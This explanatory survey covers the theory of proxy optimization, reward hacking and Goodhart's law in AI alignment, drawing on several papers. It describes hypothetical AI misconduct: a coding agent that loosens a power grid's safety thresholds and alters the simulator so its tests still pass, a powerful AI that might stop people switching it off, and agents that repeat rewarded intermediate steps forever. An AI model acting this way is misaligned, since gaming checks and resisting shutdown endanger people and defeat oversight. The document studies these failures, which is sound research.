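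With only one disagreement, the proxy can still give the worst state a score of 1, tying it with the 100 perfect states. An optimizer that breaks ties badly will choose the worst state every time, and a Boltzmann optimizer that starts from equal probabilities will end up there about 1% of the time. The perfect states also help only because scores are capped at 1. If the proxy could give the worst state a 2, a single error would again be enough to give it the highest score outright.

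### A thin spike in a continuous world

Cross and colleagues also considered a world whose states are points in an n-dimensional cube, such as all the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both value functions are continuous, and each takes every value from 0 to 1. Training now guarantees that, for a state sampled from some probability density, the chance that the two functions differ by more than α is less than β. They proved that a catastrophic proxy exists for every true value function and for all α and β between 0 and 1, however small.

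To build such a proxy, they start with the true value function and trim its extremes, raising scores near 0 and lowering scores near 1 by no more than α/2. They then pick a state b that people would score 0 and add a narrow spike that rises to 1 at b. They add a second spike, down to 0 at another state, because the definition requires the proxy to use the whole scale. Outside the spikes, the proxy differs from the true value function by less than α. The spikes are narrow enough that the chance of sampling a state inside them is below β. The proxy's only maximum is at b, so a powerful optimizer moves nearly all the probability close to b, where the true value is close to 0.

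In one dimension, with uniform sampling and a β of one in a million, each spike has to be narrower than a millionth of the world's width. In many dimensions, the spikes can be much wider. In a 100-dimensional cube, a ball with a radius one tenth of the cube's side takes up less than 10^−139 of the volume, so uniform sampling would practically never land in it. Real tests don't sample uniformly from a cube, but the calculation shows that a region tests never reach can still be wide.

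The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces such a proxy. The authors call their construction unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, they would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Learning systems seem to favour simple functions, but changing the definition of simplicity can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes.

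These results show that a low error rate on samples doesn't guarantee a safe outcome under unlimited optimization. They don't show whether a learned value function would have spikes. A second part of the paper, on proxies that include everything people care about but weigh it differently than people do, doesn't depend on spikes.

### How fast the loss grows with search

Unlimited optimizing power is an idealization, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when search is limited. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model (a learned proxy for the quality of an answer) scores them, and the highest-scoring one is selected. The paper assumes only that the reward model's squared error, averaged over answers the language model would normally write, is ε².

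They proved that in some cases the loss from choosing this way is at least about √N × ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. Suppose, for example, that one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score of 1, while all the other answers are scored correctly and none scores above 0.9. The square root of the average squared error is only 0.01. Someone who samples 10 answers has a 0.1% chance of drawing the bad one. With 10,000 answers the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is nearly 100%, so nearly all the value is lost.

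Sampling too few answers is also a problem, because there may be no good ones among them. Huang and colleagues therefore found that an intermediate number works best. They also proved a limit on every method that uses a reward model to choose an answer. In some cases, any such method must lose at least ¼√C × ε in answer quality, where ε is the reward model's error and C measures how rare good answers are among those the language model normally writes. If people want answers as good as the best 1 in 400, C is 400, and an error of 0.01 can lower quality by at least 0.05 however developers use the scores.

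They also designed a method that comes within a constant factor of this limit. It penalizes large departures from what the language model would normally write, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. So a small average error is useful if the optimizer stays close to familiar outcomes. It gives less protection to a plan that relies on an AI finding outcomes much better than any people have seen, because such outcomes are rare or absent in the data the average covers.

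### Why a small uniform error is hard to guarantee

A limit on how wrong the value function can be at any point would rule out both the crash and the spike, but such a limit is hard to establish because tests on samples mostly measure average error.

In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a neural network on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, about 70 times as large.

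They then found that, when all that is known about the target is that it is a neural network of a certain size, the number of samples any learning method needs to guarantee a small uniform error grows exponentially with the number of inputs and layers. For a target with 15 inputs, 7 layers and limits on the size of its weights, guaranteeing an error below 1/1,024 takes more samples than there are atoms in the universe. The growth is still exponential if the method can choose which points to sample. Achieving a small average error is far easier, since the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

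This result concerns the hardest target in a very broad class. Berner and colleagues point out that knowing more about the target can make the problem easy. For example, if a curve is a polynomial of degree 9, ten exact samples determine it everywhere. Wentworth hopes that human values have a short description in terms of natural abstractions. If he is right, that would supply this kind of knowledge. But it would have to be about the right concepts, because a polynomial fitted to data from another kind of curve can be wildly wrong between and beyond the samples.

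Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measured the difficulty in bits. They asked how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain if a highly capable agent is to maximize it safely. Their lower bound is

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V‖q).

For each outcome, consider the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The highest of these chances is p. V is the lowest acceptable expected reward, and q is roughly what people would get if the agent maximized an objective unrelated to their own. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability q. The factor 1/p appears because most acceptable outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

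The values of V, q and p determine whether the bound is prohibitive. If V is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not much. The paper predicts a far higher figure. In its example of an AI that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a long record of requests, data and logs. Specifying a single acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

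The bound also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. If that were true, nobody could learn human values from examples. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that all have the same value. They argue that grouping barely helps, but they assume that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. That is doubtful for a broad group, such as all the outcomes in which a town has clean water, because an AI that found one of them blocked could usually try another.

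### Proxies that can never mislead

Developers might hope for a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never conflicts with it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank any two policies, or rules for choosing actions, in opposite orders. If the pair is unhackable, a change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

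Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the owner's true reward are an unhackable pair, because whenever one set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy, it is worth at least as much to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though it is worth 1 point to the owner instead of 2.

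Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability one half earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true function. Cleaning the kitchen for certain earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true function, so the two functions disagree about which option is better.

Skalse and colleagues proved that hackable proxies are nearly unavoidable. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the AI can use any randomized policy, two reward functions form an unhackable pair only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Two linear functions are like two tilted planes above the same map. Unless one plane is flat or both slope uphill in the same direction, some step goes up on one and down on the other.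 Restricting the AI to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because even a small patch of the map contains such a step. If the AI can choose only from a finite list of policies, and some of them behave differently, there is always a proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

This doesn't prove that only an exact match is safe, because a proxy can be hackable even when optimizing it loses very little. A proxy within 0.001 of the true value everywhere is almost always hackable, but maximizing it loses at most 0.002. The paper calls its own definition arguably too strict and notes that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same criticism more firmly and proposes counting a case as reward hacking only if the true reward falls below some threshold. A threshold is much more useful for value-targeting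 plans, since people can accept a future slightly worse than the best possible one.

### Close by what measure?

A uniform error of 0.001 protects people from a strong optimizer, but an average error of 0.001 does not. When the researcher Katja Grace questioned whether a slightly wrong description of human values would ruin the future, Wentworth replied that "slightly" has no meaning without a way to measure distance. Two value functions may be close in human terms but far apart in an AI's internal representation, or the reverse. Under many mathematically simple measures, two functions can be close and still differ disastrously, and nobody knows which measure is relevant.

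Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that machine learning seems very good at learning distances. Simple hand-written rules for recognizing speech or objects are also fragile, yet trained networks do these tasks well. He said some images fool these networks because their training data is too poor to teach human concepts. He expected networks trained on richer data, including touch, sound and interaction with objects, to learn roughly the human concept of a tree.

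Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values. He also asked how anyone would know that a network had learned the human measure rather than another that predicts equally well. Shah said he was predicting what would happen, not claiming that anyone could verify it. Wentworth considered safety work useless without verification. He compared it to building the world's longest bridge, which no engineer would trust just because shorter bridges of the same design had stood.

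Much of their disagreement was therefore about what counts as a good enough reason for confidence. They were closer on the effect of optimization than they seemed. Shah's optimism depended on the AI continuing to learn, and he accepted that the result could well be bad if developers froze its learned picture of human values and then greatly increased its abilities.

In small, well-understood environments, there are good ways to measure the distance between two reward functions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why the obvious measures fail. Two reward functions with tiny values can be very close numerically and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Accuracy on a test set reflects only the kind of data in the set, and optimization moves away from that data. The STARC measures remove every difference that cannot affect the ranking of policies, rescale both functions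 to the same size, and then compute a distance d.

They proved that if someone moves from one policy to another that the proxy ranks at least as high, the loss of true reward is at most

U × (best possible true reward − worst possible true reward) × d,

where U is a constant. They also proved a matching lower bound, with a smaller constant, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other measure with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a version of their measure had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures.

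The proofs cover only finite environments. The measure also depends on how actions lead to new states, so two reward functions may be close in one environment and far apart in another. In a finite world, the uniform error is at most the average error multiplied by the number of outcomes. With 10 outcomes, a small average error therefore limits the uniform error fairly tightly, but with a million outcomes the uniform error can be up to a million times the average. The theorem still holds in a very large world, but U may be so large that the guarantee is worthless.

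### The process that acts on the error

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thought that Wentworth and Shah had both left out the process that acts on the error. He described the fragility of value as how much worse the outcome gets after a change in the goals of whoever is shaping the future. This depends on how those goals turn into outcomes. Someone who expects a single AI to take over quickly and maximize its goal will call value fragile, while someone who expects many partly aligned systems that people can keep correcting may not, even if both measure the distance between goals in the same way.

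A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring share of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If it picks from the top 1% of a familiar distribution, its average error can be at most 100 times the average across the whole distribution, while a maximizer with the same proxy has no such limit.

A theorem by Marklund and colleagues supports Turner's point. They compare the agent with a baseline, the best that anyone could do without information about the environment or the true reward. However little information about the true reward developers can communicate, some proxy containing no more than that beats the baseline at some level of optimization pressure. The theorem requires only that some of the equally promising baseline policies turn out better than others. Under the conditions of their other results, unlimited optimization of such a proxy would be catastrophic. They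 don't provide a way to find the right level of pressure in advance, and in the railway example above, good results at k = 50 did not indicate what would happen at k = 150.

Wentworth replied that studying fragility separately is useful because the answer can then apply to many scenarios, each of which would determine which outcomes are reachable. He and Turner eventually agreed on a more precise question: which changes to a value function leave its best reachable outcome nearly as good as before, and under which limits on what is reachable?

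### Two directions of change

Wentworth suggested a simple model in which a smooth value function looks like the top of a hill near the best possible state of the world. A second-order approximation describes how steeply the hill curves downward in each direction. Moving away from the top loses little value in directions where the hill is almost flat and much more where it is steep.

Suppose that

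u(x, y) = 100 − 0.01x² − 10y²,

where x and y measure how far two features of the world are from ideal. For instance, x might be the shade of the street lights and y the amount of oxygen in the air. Now suppose an AI's proxy has the same shape but puts the top of the hill in the wrong place. If the top is at x = 3 and y = 0, maximizing the proxy gives a true value of 99.91, a loss of 0.09. If it is at x = 0 and y = 3, the true value is 10, a loss of 90.

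The top has moved by the same distance in both cases, but the mistake about oxygen causes 1,000 times as much loss as the mistake about street lights. The distance between the two hilltops doesn't reflect this difference, but uniform error does. If x and y can range from −5 to 5, the uniform error is 0.39 for street lights and 390 for oxygen.

Limits on what the AI can reach also matter. If something keeps y within 0.1 of its ideal value, the loss from the AI with the wrong idea about oxygen falls from 90 to 0.1. The mismatch is now benign, though the proxy is no better. The mismatch would become exploitable again if the AI found a way around the limit.

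Wentworth said the model has a very long list of problems. Its main weakness is that it describes the value function only near the best outcome. A proxy could have a local peak in exactly the right place, with the right curvature in every direction, and still score the worst possible outcome, far from that peak, even higher.

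## A value function with an attribute missing or wrongly weighted

An AI's value function might leave out one of the things people care about, as with the mind without boredom in "Value is Fragile", or include them all but give some too much weight. The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't exclude either mistake, and both are easier to imagine than a spike at one terrible outcome, which would be an odd mistake for an AI to learn.

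### Why maximizing drives omitted attributes down

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the state of the world as a list of attributes, each of which people want more of, other things being equal. A robot changes the world to maximize a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and raising any of them uses up limited resources.

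"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if a robot settles on a state that maximizes a proxy for human utility, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level. Suppose one of them were higher. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy's score, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the robot hadn't yet reached the maximum.

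Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. In a simulation, the true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can go below 0, the highest possible true value is 20, with each attribute at 5. Maximizing the sum of the two rewarded attributes puts each at about 7.1 and the other two at 0, for a true value of about 14.1.

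Marklund and colleagues imagine a more dangerous case, in which a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The proxy leaves out the grid's safety margin, so the agent can improve its score by reducing that margin.

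The theorem assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources. A robot that could raise revenue without using anything that well-being depends on would have no reason to reduce well-being. But a more capable AI may find uses for resources that nobody can exploit today, and attributes that are now independent would then start to compete.

### The compactness condition

Having an attribute at its lowest level isn't always a great loss, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness to prove that an omission can be disastrous. The condition concerns the set of states that resources allow and that people would rate at or above a chosen threshold, ignoring the lowest possible level of each attribute. This set must be closed and bounded for every threshold. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

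"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that maximizing an incomplete proxy can make true value arbitrarily low exactly when a compactness condition holds. The condition is that, for every level of true value, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Then, for any proxy that leaves something out and any level of true value, the robot will eventually push true value below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens whatever method the robot uses to maximize the proxy.

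### Happiness and beauty

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines this argument with a smaller example. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the true value is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of happiness takes twice as many resources as the one before, and the same goes for beauty. The best plan splits the resources evenly, so that 2^x and 2^y are both 10. Happiness and beauty are then each about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64.

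Suppose an AI maximizes happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure. It lowers beauty to 0, which still uses 1 of the 20 units of resources. That leaves 19 for happiness, which reaches about 4.25. The true value is also 4.25, which is 2.40 less than the best possible.

Whether people end up worse off depends on where they started. If happiness and beauty both started at 3, the true value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both started at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25.

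The loss can also come after a period of improvement. Suppose the AI starts with both at 3, uses the spare resources to raise happiness, and then gives up beauty for more happiness:

| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| No spare resources left | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty given up | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
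| All beauty given up | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness, but the AI does it because its proxy doesn't count beauty. If beauty could fall to −10, the AI would give up 10 more units of it to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the true value would be −5.68. This is how omitting an attribute leads to arbitrarily large losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

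### Objections to compactness

Neth argues that compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail. His example satisfies compactness, yet an AI that starts with both attributes at 2 makes people better off, because beauty can't fall below 0 and so the damage is limited. The theorem shows only that omitting an attribute would be very harmful if the attributes' lowest possible levels were low enough, and in the real world they might not be.

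He also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every true value function with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose people's true value is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function violates compactness, but it ranks all states in the same order as x + y, so the best state is the same, and an AI that maximizes happiness still ends up with no beauty.

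The loss is much smaller on this new scale because the function is almost flat at high levels of happiness and beauty. People get 0.986 instead of 0.999. Whether maximizing a proxy makes things worse depends only on how people rank the states, but how much worse depends on the scale.

### When an omission does harm

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its lowest level. Since maximizing the proxy drives all omitted attributes to their lowest levels, it can't reach any of these states. The happiness example satisfies Minimal Balance, because the best state includes 3.32 units of beauty.

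People may be satisfied with less than the best, so Neth also proposes a stronger condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is now above its lowest level, and that every feasible state in which it is at its lowest level is worse than the present. If the condition holds, maximizing the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are today. It holds when happiness and beauty are both at 3, since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but fails when both are at 2.

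Some omissions do no harm. In another of Neth's examples, resources limit x + y to 5 and the true value is x + 2y. If neither attribute can fall below 0, the best plan is to put everything into y, because a unit of y uses the same resources as a unit of x and is worth twice as much. A proxy that leaves out x leads to the same plan, even though people care about x.

Neth measures the harm in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the difference in value between the best possible state and the one the AI reaches, which is 2.40 in the happiness example. Actual proxy loss is the difference in value between the present state and the one the AI reaches. It is 1.75 if both attributes start at 3 and −0.25, a gain, if they start at 2. Ideal proxy loss helps people decide whether to look for a better value function. If they would lose 1 unit of value by finding and maximizing the true function, they should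 do so, because using the proxy loses them 2.40.

The harm also depends on how attributes combine. When people add happiness and beauty together, a world without beauty still has 64% of the best possible value. If they instead multiply the two, so that neither is worth anything without the other, the same AI reduces the true value from a possible 11.0 to 0. Yudkowsky's claim about boredom depends on something like the multiplied version, in which a future that lacks one ingredient is worth almost nothing however much it has of the others. People probably add some attributes and multiply others.

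### Stopping before the loss

In the table above, people would do well if the AI stopped once it had used up the spare resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest making the AI hold every omitted attribute at its present level. It would then stop at a true value of 6.58, 99% of the best possible. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because the designers would have to protect many attributes without knowing what they are.

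They also suggest that people keep changing the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value people gain from it per unit of resources in the current state of the world. At each step, people reward only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot moves resources from the least sensitive to the most sensitive while holding the others constant. If returns diminish and costs rise in a regular way, repeating this leads to the best feasible state. Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

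Neth prefers a more modest approach, which he calls "chill optimization". People construct the best proxy they can, let the AI maximize it, and stop the AI when things start getting worse. Then they look for a better proxy and try again. They need to know only whether the true value is going up or down. Neth admits that even this can be hard to tell, because harm may be delayed and something other than the AI may be making things better or worse. A powerful AI might also prevent people from switching it off.

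An AI that wants to kill everyone can have perfectly consistent preferences, so he rejects the idea that people could avoid the problem by building an AI whose preferences satisfy the axioms of decision theory. One such axiom is that an AI that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

### Every attribute included, at the wrong rates

A proxy can include every attribute and still be wrong about how much of one is worth giving up for another. Cross and colleagues call this a tradeoff proxy. They require only that it is continuous and increases whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

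An AI that maximizes such a proxy ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states from which it can't raise one attribute without lowering another. In Neth's example, the frontier is the curve 2^x + 2^y = 20, which runs from all happiness at one end to all beauty at the other. The worst feasible state, which has no happiness and no beauty, is not on the frontier.

Cross and colleagues proved that when attributes are bounded, every point on the frontier is the unique maximum of some tradeoff proxy. Optimizing a bad enough proxy can therefore lead to the frontier state people like least. In Neth's example, that state is worth 4.25, the same value people get when the proxy leaves out beauty altogether.

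They illustrate this with an AI that runs a restaurant. Its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it can measure both accurately. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. Some proxies that reward both attributes still lead the AI to serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if that state is on the frontier. This requires an unusual world, in which every other state has more of one attribute than the worst state but less of another. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but not very natural. At the opposite extreme, a single state has the most of every attribute. Every tradeoff proxy then leads to that state, so wrong weights do no harm. As with their spikes, the theorem shows that bad proxies exist but not how often training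 would produce them.

### How wrong the weights have to be

Suppose the proxy in Neth's example is wx + y, where the correct weight w is 1. The AI chooses levels at which 2^x is w times 2^y, so as long as some beauty remains, the loss in true value is

log₂[(1 + w)² / 4w].

| Weight on happiness | Happiness | Beauty | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 3.39 | 3.25 | 6.64 | 0.003 |
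| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4.06 | 1.74 | 5.80 | 0.85 |
| 19 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 2.40 |

People lose about 0.05% of the best possible value when the weight on happiness is 10% too high, and less than 3% even when it is double what it should be. These losses are small because, near the best state, the AI gains almost as much happiness as it gives up in beauty. At a weight of 19 or more, the AI gives up all beauty, as it would if the proxy left beauty out.

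Suppose the true value is a weighted sum of n attributes, each between 0 and B, and each of the proxy's weights is off by at most δ. The proxy's uniform error is then at most nδB, so by the 2ε bound, maximizing it loses at most 2nδB. With 10 attributes between 0 and 10 and weights off by at most 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2. Leaving out one attribute with a weight of 1 can produce an error of 10, which raises the bound to 20.

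A small weighting error can completely change what an AI does while losing people little of what they value. Suppose people have 10 units of resources to divide between happiness and beauty, and value them at 1.01 and 1 per unit. They would put everything into happiness, for a value of 10.1. An AI with the two weights swapped would put everything into beauty, which people would value at 10, about 1% less.

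If attributes can grow without limit, even an error of 0.001 in a weight can eventually create a large gap between the proxy and the true value. But if every attribute contributes positively to the total and each weight is off by at most 10%, the proxy is always between 0.9 and 1.1 times the true value. The AI's choice is then worth at least 0.9/1.1, or 82%, of the best possible, however large the attributes grow. Omitting an attribute puts its weight off by 100%, which reduces the guaranteed share to zero.

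This guarantee fails when large benefits and harms nearly cancel out. Suppose one plan brings 10 units of benefit and no harm, while another brings 1,000 units of benefit and 1,050 of harm. People score the plans 10 and −50. A proxy that overrates benefits by 10% scores them 11 and 50, so the AI picks the harmful plan. A more powerful AI can bring about larger benefits and harms, so a weighting error that was harmless in a weaker system can lead a stronger one to pick a harmful plan.

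### Means mistaken for ends

A proxy can also reward something that people want only for what it leads to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. In the second case, she would welcome a healthier ice cream, but an assistant that assumed she liked the taste of vegetables would cook more of them. It could make this mistake even if its concepts of vegetables and health matched human ones.

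In chess, the difference between means and ends is clear. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that players protect the queen only because it helps them win. A reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position is therefore enough for a chess program. Most human goals are harder to separate from the steps towards them.

Marklund and colleagues use a world of three states to show what can go wrong. The common state gives a reward of 0 per step, the middle state −1, and the goal M, a large number. At each step, the AI can stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε. Moving on from the middle state always leads to the goal, and from the goal the AI always returns to the common state. People want the highest average reward per step.

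The best policy is to always try to move on, which earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, this is about 0.97. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the middle state 5 instead of −1, as a reward for getting close to the goal. Always trying to move on earns 1.03 per step on the proxy, but staying in the middle state earns 5. The AI therefore stays there forever, and people get −1 per step, the worst possible average.

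The error of 6 is about six times the best achievable average, even though it is small compared with the goal's reward of 100. The example is therefore consistent with the 2ε bound. The AI behaves perfectly if the proxy gives the middle state anything less than 0.99, but it stops going to the goal if the proxy gives that state even slightly more than 0.99.

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more general result about this world. They consider proxies that are equivalent to

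(1 − β) × reward + β × long-run value,

where a state's long-run value includes the rewards people can expect to follow from it. For any fixed β above zero, an AI that maximizes the proxy gets stuck in the middle state if M is large enough and ε small enough. For a β of 1%, their proof needs an M above 90,000 and an ε below 1/300. The long-run value of the middle state is then so high that 1% of it adds nearly 900 to the state's reward, about three times the best possible average. A small share of the wrong ingredient can be a large uniform error.

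### Learning means from people's choices

A common way to train a reward model is to show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes people judge only the rewards within each clip. But people also care about what is likely to happen next, so they may prefer a clip that ends close to the goal even if nothing good has happened yet.

Marklund and colleagues proved that this can make the learned reward entirely wrong. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting state and choose based on the long-run value of where each step leads. If the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward with unlimited data equals the long-run value plus a constant. In the three-state world with ε at 0.01, the AI then gets stuck for any M above about 1.01. More data doesn't help, because the method rests on a wrong assumption about what the choices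 mean.

In a 2018 experiment, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained AI systems to play Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The AI climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward gave it points for being close to success.

Marklund and colleagues imagine a more harmful version, an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. An AI that learned from therapists' choices might reward each short success as an end in itself. Since a cured patient no longer needs therapy, the AI could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. As in the three-state world, the AI can repeat the means indefinitely but can't keep returning to the end people want.

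Some rewards for means are harmless. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an AI that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Because it got a reward for moving closer to its goal, it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. The AI gains points for getting closer and loses the same number for moving away, so circling earns nothing. In the three-state world, an AI rewarded this way would gain nothing extra by staying in the middle.

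This works when designers know which rewards are for progress and can add them separately. When an AI learns from people's choices, it has to work out how much of each choice reflects an end and how much reflects a means. Van Roy describes a method he and Marklund proposed in 2024. It scores a clip by the rewards within it plus the long-run value of its final state, and learns both from people's choices. An AI could then maximize the rewards alone. But Marklund and colleagues caution that perfectly separating the two may be too difficult, and in their three-state world even a slight mixture of them can keep the AI from reaching the goal.

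## Choosing the best-scoring option when scores contain random error

Leaving out beauty or rewarding a means is a systematic error, but scores can also be wrong at random. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans and a panel of experts scores each one. Each score u′ is the plan's true value u plus an independent error x. The AI carries out the plan with the highest score. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. How much people lose depends mainly on how common very large errors are.

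### Normally distributed errors

Suppose true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 1,000 plans then scores about 4.6 on average, but its true value is only about 2.3, because selection favours lucky errors as much as good plans. For normal distributions, the expected true value of a plan with score t is

E[u | u′ = t] = t × Cov(u, u′) / Var(u′).

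Here the covariance is 1 and the variance of the scores is 2, so on average half of any score is error.

Choosing from more plans still helps. The highest-scoring of a million plans scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. The score overstates the value by more than before, but the plan is better. Larger errors slow this improvement but don't reverse it. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is worth about 0.3, and the highest-scoring of a million is worth about 0.5.

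### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are at least 5 above it. An error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1, has a heavy-tailed distribution. Among such errors, 75% of those that reach 10 also reach 11, and 97% of those that reach 100 also reach 101.

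The table compares this power-law error with a normal error of the same variance, 0.75. True values are standard normal in both cases, and each entry is the average true value of the plans that survive selection.

| Plans kept | Normal error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Top 10% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Top 3% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Top one in a million | 3.7 | 0.03 |

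Keeping the top 10% of plans gives about the same results with either kind of error. As selection gets stricter, the plans chosen using scores with power-law errors get worse until they are hardly better than plans picked at random.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain the difference by asking how a plan is most likely to reach a very high score. If true value and error are both standard normal, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from 3 points of value and 3 of error as from 6 points of error alone. A high score therefore usually contains some of each. With heavy tails, one large contribution is more likely than two medium ones. If large errors are also more common than large true values, that contribution is nearly always error.

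They proved that under certain conditions, the expected true value of plans scoring above t falls back to the average for all plans as t increases. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the full version. Besides independence, it requires that:

- The true value has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, it is nearly always because one of them is.
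- The true value has a much thinner tail than the error. For some p above 1, t^p × P(u > t) / P(x > t) must go to 0 as t increases.

The proof works because a heavy tail is nearly flat at large values. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and errors follow the 1/x³ rule. A plan worth 0 needs an error of at least 1,000 to pass, and a plan worth 2 needs at least 998. The better plan is only 0.6% more likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence that a plan is good. Plans worth hundreds of points would have a substantial advantage, but they are too rare to affect the average.

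Thomas and Kwa also proved that stricter selection can instead raise the expected true value without limit. This happens if the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true values have no upper limit. For any amount c, a plan worth less than c needs an error at least 1 point larger to reach the threshold than a plan worth more than c + 1 does. As the threshold rises, that extra point becomes ever more unlikely, so nearly all the winners are worth more than c.

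A commenter objected to calling the heavy-tailed case "catastrophic", since a return to the average only puts people back where they started. The reply was that this depends on what the average is. An average plan by ordinary people is fairly safe, but an average action drawn from a superintelligent system's random actions might put the world irreversibly into a random state.

### Negative correlation among the winners

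*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies whether higher scores still indicate better options among the top-scoring ones. It calls Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between score and true value falls to about zero among these options, and strong if the correlation becomes negative.

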